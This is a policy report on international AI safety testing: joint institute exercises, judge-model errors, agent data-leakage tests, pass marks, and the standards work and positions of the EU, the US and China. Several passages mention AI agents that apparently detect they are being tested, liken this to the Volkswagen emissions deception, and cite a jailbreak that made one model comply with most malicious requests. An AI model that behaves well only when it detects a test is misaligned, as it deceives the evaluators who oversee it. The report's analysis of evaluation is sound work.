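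Models used to judge agents made similar mistakes. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people failed it for going along with the request, but some judge models passed it because it had not finished. The judge models were usually more lenient than people, though both were stricter in Mandarin.

An overall pass rate can hide these errors. The Japanese team checked one agent's work on the 156 English tasks. On the 93 malicious requests, people passed the agent on 46 and the judge passed it on 61. On the 38 tasks with a hidden malicious instruction, people passed it on 25 and the judge on only 10. Both gave it 17 passes on the other 25 tasks. The judge's errors cancelled out, so both totals were 88 passes, or 56%.

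Human reviewers are imperfect too. In the language exercise, four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Reviewers could also see the judge's verdict, which may have influenced them. The organisers hid the verdict in the agent exercise, but national teams still reported different pass rates for Model A on the English tasks: 57.1% in Canada's analysis, 59.5% in South Korea's and 60% in France's. The teams may have counted technical failures differently. They also had to settle questions with no obvious answer, such as whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

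### Korea and Singapore build the same test twice

The UK AI Security Institute's report on the Network's July 2026 meeting did not mention a fourth group exercise, but South Korea and Singapore had carried out a smaller one by themselves. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) first described it in January. The two countries' institutes tested whether agents leak data during ordinary office work, such as processing a refund or welcoming a new employee, when nobody is attacking them.

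The institutes designed the scenarios together, but each built its own test system. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that they kept the differences on purpose, to see whether the same problems appeared under both sets of conditions. For instance, a language model played the human user in both systems, but Korea's agent had to call on this user when it needed information, while Singapore's system had the agent and user take turns. None of the three agents they tested was fully correct and fully safe across all the scenarios.

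The institutes also addressed some of the earlier problems with judges. They replaced broad questions with narrow factual ones. A judge had to check whether an email contained a software password, rather than anything "sensitive". They also scored correctness and safety separately. If an agent never sent the email, they left the safety question out of the score and recorded how often this happened. An incompetent agent could still earn a high safety score by failing before it reached the risky steps, but the record would show how few safety questions had counted.

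Having several institutes run the same test with separately built testing systems seems a better model for future exercises than having one institute run everything. If two of these systems reveal the same failure, a bug in one of them is unlikely to be the cause. But when the scores differ, the institutes have more possible causes to investigate.

### Could two countries share a pass mark?

Suppose countries A and B both require a model to refuse at least 80% of fraud requests, and each draws its own 100 requests at random. If the model's true refusal rate is 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points. The 95% interval is therefore 1.96 × 4, or about 8 points either way. With 1,000 requests, it shrinks to about 2.5 points either way.

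A model exactly on the pass mark will get opposite verdicts from A and B about half the time, even with 1,000 requests each. The larger test helps when the model is slightly above or below the pass mark. If its true rate is 83%, A and B will disagree about 29% of the time with 100 requests each, but only about 1% of the time with 1,000.

They could avoid most of these disagreements by using identical requests, but then an unlucky selection would mislead both. They could also require the whole 95% interval to lie above 80%. A model would then have to score about 87% on 100 requests, or a little over 82% on 1,000. This rule would give developers a reason to ask for larger tests, but it would also fail some models that should pass.

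Adding more prompts to a test does not remove judge error. Suppose people would accept a share *p* of the answers, and the judge accepts all of those but also wrongly accepts a share *m* of the rest. The judge's pass rate will be *p* + *m*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 80% and *m* is one half, the judge will pass 90% of the answers.

This is almost exactly what happened in Japan's part of the language exercise. Of 400 answers from one model, people accepted 319 (80%) and the judge accepted 359 (90%). The judge rejected only 41 of the 81 answers that people rejected, and none that they accepted. With a pass mark of 85%, the model would have failed in a country that relied on people and passed in one that relied on the judge.

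The second country also could not just deduct ten points from every score, because the difference was less than five points for the other model. People accepted 92.5% of that model's answers, and the judge accepted 97.25%. Testers need to check the judge against people again for each model and language, at least until they know that its errors are stable.

### How far can governments compare their results?

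The exercises give good evidence that institutes can find the cause of a discrepancy on a simple test when they share everything, but much less evidence that two governments working separately would get the same result on a safety test. Singapore ran most of the language tests and most of the leakage and fraud tests, while the other members mainly translated prompts and scored answers. In the hacking tests, the three teams divided the settings among themselves, so they learned more about the settings than about whether their results matched.

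The samples were also small. Most of the language results, and all the main leakage and fraud results, came from a single run, although a few trial repeats in English and Japanese gave consistent answers. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the 95% interval is about 8 points either way, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance. Some languages had only one reviewer, so there was no way to check whether another reviewer would have judged the answers differently.

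The tests relied heavily on public benchmarks, whose questions developers may have included in training data. If two institutes agree on a score, they may both have measured how well the model memorised the test. Agents also sometimes seemed to detect that they were in a simulation. Repeating the test in another country would not correct either problem.

None of the exercises focused on the most capable models of its time. As Seah and colleagues acknowledge, for example, the conclusion that extra tokens hardly help may not hold for a stronger agent that can use them. Better models might make fewer careless mistakes as judges, but they could also produce harmful answers that are harder to recognise.

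The pilot's success may be hard to repeat on the tests where governments most need comparable results. The three teams found out why their maths scores differed by reading one another's code and transcripts. In a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the transcripts might be dangerous, and a government may be unwilling to show them even to an ally.

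## How do shared methods become formal standards and legal duties?

A testing method binds a company only when a government makes it part of a law, a regulator treats it as the way to comply with a law, or a customer writes it into a contract. The European Union has gone furthest by requiring developers of the most capable models to test them, and a voluntary code sets out most of the testing method. The United States relies on voluntary guidance. Most of the formal international standards on AI testing are still drafts.

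The International Network's rule against tuning prompts on the questions used for the final score, for example, could become binding by several routes, some much slower than others.

### Through ISO and IEC

The slowest route is through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. The two organizations write AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 1/SC 42. An AI safety institute has no vote there, so it would have to persuade its national standards body to propose the standard, or get its staff appointed to a working group. Experts from the member countries draft the text, the committee comments on it, and the national bodies vote. A full international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes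 are against.

Each country has one vote, so Luxembourg's vote counts as much as China's. Large companies have no vote, but they can afford to send experts to years of meetings, which probably matters more than the final ballot. SC 42 also includes countries that the International Network leaves out. Its April 2026 meeting in Singapore drew more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts, including Americans and Chinese, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026).

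*AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, reports that SC 42 had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more. Many concern terminology, data quality or management. The best-known, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its use of AI. A company can be certified to it without anyone testing its models for dangerous abilities. The documents closest to the institutes' work are in the ISO/IEC 42119 series.

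| Part | Subject | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Applying existing software-testing standards to AI | Available since November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation, including simulation and evaluation | Late draft |
| 7 | Red-teaming | In development since April 2025 |
| 8 | Quality and safety of AI that answers text prompts with text | Early draft, proposed by Singapore |

The rule about unseen questions would fit best in Part 8, which ISO describes as covering test methods, the interpretation of results and documentation. But Part 8 builds on Part 7, the red-teaming document, so a delay to Part 7 could also delay Part 8. All four parts are technical specifications, which ISO uses for subjects that are still developing. The committee can approve a technical specification by a two-thirds vote, without the wider ballot that a full standard needs.

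A finished ISO standard is voluntary, but it can gain legal force indirectly. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments that regulate products must generally use a relevant international standard as a basis for their rules, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate. The agreement covers goods, and lawyers disagree about how far it applies to an AI model that people use over the internet.

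### Through the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness's *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported, and the Commission can now fine their developers. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised, up-to-date methods, but does not specify which methods.

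Most of the detail comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drew up for the Commission. Companies can choose whether to sign it, and Meta refused in July 2025. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that they do.

Under the Code's third appendix, model evaluations must have three qualities:

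- Internal validity means that the result is sound on its own terms, and not the product of a bug, a leaked answer or luck. The hacking test that gave agents the wrong file name fell short of this.
- External validity means that the result is a good guide to what happens outside the test. A model that behaves well only because it has detected the test would undermine it.
- Reproducibility means that someone else can repeat the test and get a consistent result, as the three institutes eventually did with school maths.

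A company that tuned its prompts on the final questions would probably fail on internal validity, so the Network's rule in effect already applies to the Code's signatories, even though no standards body has adopted it. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices, from test design to documentation, that may help testers achieve all three qualities.

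The Code also requires signatories to elicit a model's capabilities with methods that are at least state of the art and that match what a likely attacker could do, according to Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). If criminals could plausibly fine-tune a model or give it hacking tools, the company should test it under those conditions too. The phrase "state of the art" lets the requirement rise as methods improve, without anyone amending the Code. The company decides what counts as state of the art, unless the Commission challenges its judgment.

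Outside testing is closer to compulsory than it is in the Seoul commitments. Signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators and give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal workings and a version with the fewest safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: a company can skip outside testing if its model is comparably safe to one already assessed, or if it cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exception makes sense while qualified testers are scarce, but it could let a company avoid testing by not looking very hard.

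In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which three advocacy groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results and, where necessary, to escalate from questions to its own evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Their criticism is fair, because the EU has made testing a binding duty but has not yet shown that it can routinely verify the tests.

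### Europe's late standards

The Code was meant to fill a gap until formal European standards arrived, and for frontier models it may have to do so for years. Companies have a strong reason to want harmonised standards, because authorities must presume that a provider following one complies with the matching part of the law. A standard is harmonised if the European Commission has requested it and then listed it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the presumption puts the burden of proof on the authorities. Following the Code does not give a provider this presumption.

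European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their joint committee, JTC 21, received its first request in May 2023 and missed the deadline of April 2025. It also missed the revised deadline, whether that was August 2025, as the Parliament's researchers report, or August 2026, as a Council of the EU presentation states.

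In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and that a draft could skip the final vote if it did well in the public consultation. JTC 21 would then deal with any comments in the next edition. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members were worried about the effect on consensus. Their concern is serious because much of a standard's authority comes from the number of parties who had a chance to object.

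The first harmonised standard, on quality management, reached the Official Journal in October 2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported. The rest were still in development. Several might not arrive until April 2027, and the Commission was drafting guidelines in case they were late, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*.

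In May 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. Most of these rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as machinery apply from 2 August 2028. The duties for frontier models began on time, perhaps because there had been no plan to wait for a standard.

Europe's standards may not match the international ones. The Commission prefers to use ISO's work where it can, but it found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the Act's requirements on quality management, so it asked for a new standard. In 2024 JTC 21 also declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). A company that sells worldwide could end up following both sets.

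Outsiders find the process hard to follow because the working drafts are confidential. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Transparency matters more here than for an ordinary technical document because these drafts will help determine what counts as obeying the law.

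### Through voluntary use in the United States

The American route starts with voluntary guidance. On 30 January 2026 NIST opened a 60-day consultation on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on how to choose and run automated tests of language models and report the results. Within six months, a guidance document from the ten-member International Network had drawn heavily on the draft, citing its initial version. The borrowed material includes three principles for designing a test: make results comparable, make the test resemble real use, and control costs.

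CAISI has since turned to a type of test that the Network's guidance leaves out. In November 2026 it asked for comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers studies of how much AI improves people's performance. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's current name for AI in general.) If the Network adopts this draft as readily as the first, American methods could become the shared ones for a test that is important for assessing the risk of biological weapons.

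Voluntary guidance can still become binding. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework began as voluntary guidance in 2014, and three years later a presidential order required federal agencies to use it. NIST expects AI 800-2 to inform purchasing decisions, and a government department could refuse to buy a model unless the supplier had tested it according to the guidance. A court might also treat the guidance as evidence of what a careful developer would do, though it would not have to.

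For now, the American government tests frontier models with their developers' agreement. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* lists CAISI's voluntary arrangements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies is also voluntary. NIST also tries to speed up formal standards by offering standards bodies early texts to work from, which it calls "zero drafts".

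### Through reports to the OECD

The G7 countries chose to rely on disclosure by companies. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, they launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, companies have been able to describe how they follow the code in a standard OECD questionnaire, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

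By late November 2026 the OECD had listed 60 reports (25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026) from about 44 organisations. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had each reported twice. Meta, xAI and the main Chinese developers had no reports on the list. Mistral had none either, although it was among more than 50 organisations that had promised to use the new version of the questionnaire (OECD, 2026).

The total is a poor measure of reporting on frontier models, since it includes a French transport operator and a Korean preparatory school. The new version is partly meant to attract smaller organisations, so the total could keep rising without covering any more frontier developers. Readers can compare companies' answers to the same questions, but the OECD publishes the reports without checking them, so it would not catch a company that described its tests inaccurately.

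### How a kettle gets its certificates

None of these routes obliges one country to accept another's test results. For electrical goods, the IEC has for decades run a scheme that provides for this. A manufacturer sends a kettle to an approved laboratory, which tests it against the IEC's safety standard for household appliances. The standard sets the test methods and the limits, such as how much current may leak from the casing. A certification body then issues a certificate, which its counterparts in other member countries accept as evidence when the manufacturer applies for their safety marks. They test again only for national differences declared in advance, such as mains voltage.

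The arrangement requires participants to trust laboratories that most of them will never visit. The international standard ISO/IEC 17025 sets out what a competent laboratory needs, such as trained staff, calibrated instruments and good records. A national accreditation body inspects the laboratory, and accreditation bodies from other countries inspect the national body. In 2000, accreditation bodies from 28 economies agreed to accept one another's accreditations on this basis. Laboratories also measure identical samples and compare their results, much as the institutes have done in their joint testing exercises.

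| Condition for recognition | Kettles | Frontier AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed method | A standard for each type of appliance | Partly, for automated tests |
| Agreed limits | In the same standard | No |
| Stable product | Changes to the design may need a new test | No; providers can change a model or its filters at any time |
| Laboratories that get matching results | Regular comparisons | Shown on school maths, but not on most safety tests |
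| Accredited testers | Yes | No common scheme |
| Authorities that accept foreign results | Yes, within the scheme | No general agreement |

Accreditation may be the easiest of the missing conditions to meet. SC 42 has published requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems, and is drafting guidance on certification schemes for AI systems themselves. But accreditation shows only that a laboratory can run a test properly, not that the test measures the right thing, so governments that accredit testers before settling the test methods may gain false confidence.

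Recognizing another government's test results can also spread a mistake. Under EU rules, a carmaker that wins approval for a model in one member state can sell it in all of them. Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. The approvals remained valid across the EU until the deception was exposed in 2015, and regulators later added tests on real roads. Some AI models can detect tests without being programmed to. Two governments might therefore begin with a narrow agreement, perhaps to accept each other's results on data leakage, and keep the right to repeat a test without warning.

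### Can a standard keep up with the models?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 five months later. At that pace, a developer would release three to seven new versions in the 18 to 36 months that an ISO document usually takes.

| What | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 | 5 months |
| From the Network's San Diego meeting to its first guidance | 7 months |
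| Drafting of the EU's Code of Practice | About 9 months |
| An ISO document | 18 to 36 months |
| First harmonised standard under the AI Act, from request to Official Journal | 41 months |

The red-teaming specification has taken longer to write than new models have taken to appear. ISO registered the project on 15 April 2025, the day before OpenAI released its o3 model. The specification was still unfinished in November 2026, by which time OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra.

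Defenders of formal standards reply that a standard for a process goes out of date much more slowly than a particular test does. GSM8K, the maths test in the institutes' pilot, came out in 2021, and by late 2024 it was so easy that it no longer separated the best models. Advice to keep some questions unseen or to check for leaked answers would have been just as useful in 2021 as it is now. Part 2 of the new series applies ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a set of software testing standards whose first parts appeared in 2013. These outlasted several generations of software because they cover how to plan and document tests, and let testers choose the test cases.

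This reply is good, but it covers only part of what governments need. Like the Network's guidance, a process standard does not make scores comparable or set the score that a regulator should treat as too dangerous. Even some procedures may become outdated quickly. For example, an instruction to read a model's written reasoning for signs of deception would lose much of its value if models stopped writing out their reasoning.

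Roberts and Ziosi propose dividing the work between standards bodies and quicker institutions, which could help here. A formal standard could require testers to use a current benchmark from a list, and the AI safety institutes could update the list every few months. The institutes would then in effect decide what companies must do to comply with the law. Legislators would have to give them that authority explicitly, and companies would probably demand a right to challenge their choices.

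## What do the United States and China want from international testing?

The United States wants other countries to adopt voluntary testing methods that Americans have largely written, and it rejects any international body with authority over American AI companies. China wants the rules to come from forums where it has a seat, above all the United Nations. Both governments say that people must stay in control of AI. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and the American side expects it to cover how each country tests models before release.

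An international standard would have little effect without the United States and China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%.

### The American position

CAISI's job is both to test AI models and to promote American interests. When the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, it told the centre to test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also told CAISI to look for backdoors and covert influence in rivals' models, oppose unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology, and help secure American "dominance" of international AI standards. In its February 2026 statement on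 the International Network, NIST said CAISI would advocate both for American interests and for evaluation methods that reflect "gold-standard measurement science".

These aims are usually compatible, because a sound test is useful to everyone. They could conflict if a sound test made an American model look dangerous, or required more access than American companies wanted to give. Mistrust of the tester is another difficulty. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The result may well be right, but a Chinese official could easily dismiss it because CAISI had instructions to look for faults in rivals' models.

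The American government has consistently opposed global governance of AI. Its delegation in New Delhi opposed any international mandate over AI, and five months earlier the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of the technology. Trump repeated the point in November 2026 at the summit of the Asia-Pacific economic group APEC in Shenzhen, though reports differ on his wording. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", while Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation. "Globalist" would limit his objection to international rules, whereas "robust" would extend it to strong rules of any kind,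 including American ones.

At home, the US government has asked for more testing without requiring it. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before deployment. A month later Trump signed an executive order under which developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. According to Tanner and colleagues, the order rules out compulsory licensing and never directly mentions testing. It puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives NIST only a consultative role, and it is unclear whether this access will feed into CAISI's evaluations. CAISI, which represents the United States in the International Network, may therefore not see everything the government learns about a new model.

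The US government has also asked for outside scrutiny. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

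An auditor usually checks whether a company follows its own procedures. The accord might therefore help show that a company ran the tests it promised, but not that they were the right tests. The January standards could partly solve this problem if they specify what a company must test and record. They would also be ready almost five months before the Geneva summit, where other governments may be looking for a text to copy.

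### How a domestic standard becomes the international default

A domestic standard can spread without a treaty. A company that has set up its tests and records to satisfy its home government will prefer to offer the same ones abroad. Governments with few experts of their own may accept them, because otherwise they would have to pay for a different method. International bodies then tend to start from existing text, as the International Network did with NIST's draft on automated tests.

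Encryption is a good precedent. In 1997 NIST opened a public competition for a new encryption method. Cryptographers from several countries tried to break one another's proposals, and NIST chose a Belgian design, which became a US government standard in 2001. Companies built it into products sold worldwide, and ISO and IEC included it in an international standard in 2005.

Much of the world accepted the American standard because outsiders had been able to try to break it. NIST lost some trust in 2013, when leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency had planted a weakness in another NIST standard, a method for generating random numbers. NIST withdrew that standard the following year. An American standard for AI testing would face similar suspicion if foreign testers could not examine how it worked.

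American officials have not always presented their methods as neutral. In May 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States would put its best practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) interprets this as an ambition to compete over norms. That seems fair, given the Commerce Department's earlier statements about dominance.

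The American government could also spread its testing preferences through Pax Silica, a diplomatic group it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. The group had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. It concerns supply chains rather than testing, but a country that buys American chips and models may find it convenient to adopt American tests too. According to Tanner and colleagues, many members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, because the American government had held up the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That worry may also make them reluctant to depend on American testing methods.

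China's open-weight models give it a similar route. Developers around the world build on them because they are cheap and capable. Fudan University expects the surrounding tools and cloud services to spread with them. Chinese benchmarks could spread in the same way, especially in countries where few people can afford American models.

### The Chinese position

China set out its position in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It proposed a risk-based system of testing and assessment. It also supported discussion within the UN of an international institution for AI, called for a stronger voice for developing countries, and opposed exclusive groups.

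China's position has changed little since. When asked in September 2026 whether talks with Washington would be enough to govern AI globally, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In November, when a journalist asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, the ministry objected to drawing ideological lines and forming closed "small circles", according to 曾's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

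China has an interest in this view because it is outside the International Network and Pax Silica but has a seat in every UN body and the support of many developing countries. Its objection may still be right, since the Network's ten members write guidance that testers everywhere may end up using, and most countries have no part in drafting it.

No single Chinese body corresponds to CAISI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates public AI services, and a national committee, TC260, writes many of the relevant standards. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs benchmarks. In February 2025 several universities and institutes, including CAICT, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Because it is a coalition, foreign institutes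 may struggle to tell who can make a commitment on China's behalf.

China's domestic rules are in one respect more advanced than anything the International Network has agreed, because they specify a pass mark. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to assess its security and register it with the CAC. A TC260 document of February 2024 explains how to do the assessment:

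| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Are the model's answers acceptable? | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does it refuse questions that it should refuse? | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer questions that it should answer? | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last test prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything. The document was formally guidance, but a provider that wanted to register had good reason to follow it. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

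However, these tests do not mainly concern the dangers that ministers discussed in Seoul. A model could pass every test in the table and still be able to help someone make a biological weapon. The document lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values" such as inciting people to overthrow the state. Others include discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of privacy.

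Chinese bodies have started to address such dangers separately. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make weapons, but sets no pass mark for either. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with "red lines" for severe risks. The laboratory then tested various Chinese and foreign models and found that none had crossed the red lines.

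Outside experts disagree about how seriously the Chinese government takes these risks. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 dialogue in which some participants thought that Chinese policymakers would act on catastrophic risk only after seeing evidence of artificial general intelligence. Others thought that American actions and new frontier models had already begun to change the policymakers' minds.

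China is promoting its own evaluation work abroad, partly through UN meetings. In Geneva in July 2026, CAICT launched the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems, which invites organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and testing capacity. The initiative resembles the Trusted AI Commons from New Delhi, and the two could easily duplicate each other.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

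China has also founded an international organisation for AI, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and on 16 July 2026 twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it, with its headquarters in Shanghai. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries.

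The organisation's stated purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance in AI, which is too general to establish a testing method, a pass mark or a duty to test. Participants in the July dialogue called it more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and said it had no Western members and few African ones. The criticism about African membership seems too harsh, since African countries make up about a third of the founders.

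The organisation may become more important for testing later. Many of its members have no AI safety institute, and a permanent body could offer them training, benchmarks and Chinese models to test. If it does, they may learn Chinese methods first and find the International Network's guidance unfamiliar. China would then have made its methods the default for part of the world, as the United States hopes to do with its own methods elsewhere.

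### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have discussed AI at several meetings since 2024, with a long gap after Trump returned to office.

| Date and place | Result on AI |
|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | First government dialogue on AI, about risks and governance |
| November 2024, Lima | The leaders affirm that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026, Beijing | The leaders agree to start a government dialogue |
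| September 2026, Washington | Agreement on the dialogue and on a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Agreement on human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent |

At the Beijing meeting, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, did not settle what the dialogue would cover. Bessent said it would include a protocol on best practices to keep models away from "non-state actors". Fudan University points out that this focus lets the two governments discuss a common threat without limiting what either state does. It also matches one of the two dangers that ministers named in Seoul.

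The American and Chinese versions of the September agreement use different terms, although the agreement is only a few sentences long. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text had "AI" in both places, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Yet CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". This difference probably does no harm, because each side knows what the other means. Differences over terms such as "serious incident" could cause more trouble, since officials may have only hours to decide whether one has happened.

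On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be the first such exchange that the two governments have publicly planned. It might produce shared vocabulary, and perhaps some shared methods, but it would not oblige either side to accept the other's results.

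It is not clear that the exchange has begun. In Shenzhen nine days later, Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention testing, and neither does the account of Bessent's post-trip interview in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent presented the agreement on military decisions as one of the trip's main achievements. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

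*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social-media account linked to Chinese state television, proposes that the United States and China first agree how to classify and grade risks, including which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by the law professor Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin, argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

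Abiri's subject is closer to a testing standard, but the commentary's order makes sense because a common scale for incidents would be useful even if the countries never agreed on a duty to test. It would also show whether their officials can describe the same events in the same terms. It might help them begin to set thresholds too, because a government that has defined a serious loss of control can test for one.

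### Scientists have gone further

Chinese and Western scientists have been more specific than their governments. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, researchers including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao supported a set of red lines. They said, for example, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or substantially help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Two months later, ministers in Seoul named similar dangers. At a later meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists called on governments to set red lines that others could verify.

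These statements show that experts from both countries can agree on which abilities to worry about. They are weaker evidence of what governments would accept, because the participants speak for themselves and scientists who worry about severe risks are more likely to attend. The participants also did not have to decide who would run the tests or see the results.

Regional governments might offer another way to start. A California state senator, Jerry McNerney, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could build trust and a framework with China while the federal government moved more slowly. His offer has practical significance because California is home to several frontier developers, but a state cannot give China access to anything that federal export controls forbid.

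### Where the two positions differ

| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets standards? | NIST and CAISI with industry, then voluntary groups and standards bodies | National committees at home; the UN, standards bodies and its own organisation abroad |
| Which risks count? | Mainly cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and threats from rivals' models | Political and social harms in binding rules; weapons and loss of control in guidance |
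| Who gets access to models? | Government testers, if the developer agrees | Regulators, before a public launch; anyone, once a developer releases the weights |
| What is shared? | General methods and, under the new agreement, news of incidents | Benchmarks, open-weight models and, under the new agreement, news of incidents |

The United States and China are closest to agreeing on who should set technical standards. Experts from both countries already serve on SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, and neither government has asked to replace it. They disagree more about political bodies, and that disagreement could spread. Tanner and colleagues report a warning that the two countries may split over standards for AI agents, which would be unfortunate because few of those standards exist yet.

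The two countries' different views of risk would make a common test hard to score. A Chinese tester would probably pass a model that refused to answer a question about the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. CAISI, which has measured how often Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's narratives, would probably count the refusal as a fault. Better testing methods would not resolve this disagreement, but the countries could leave out political content and test only for harms that both recognise, such as help with a chemical weapon.

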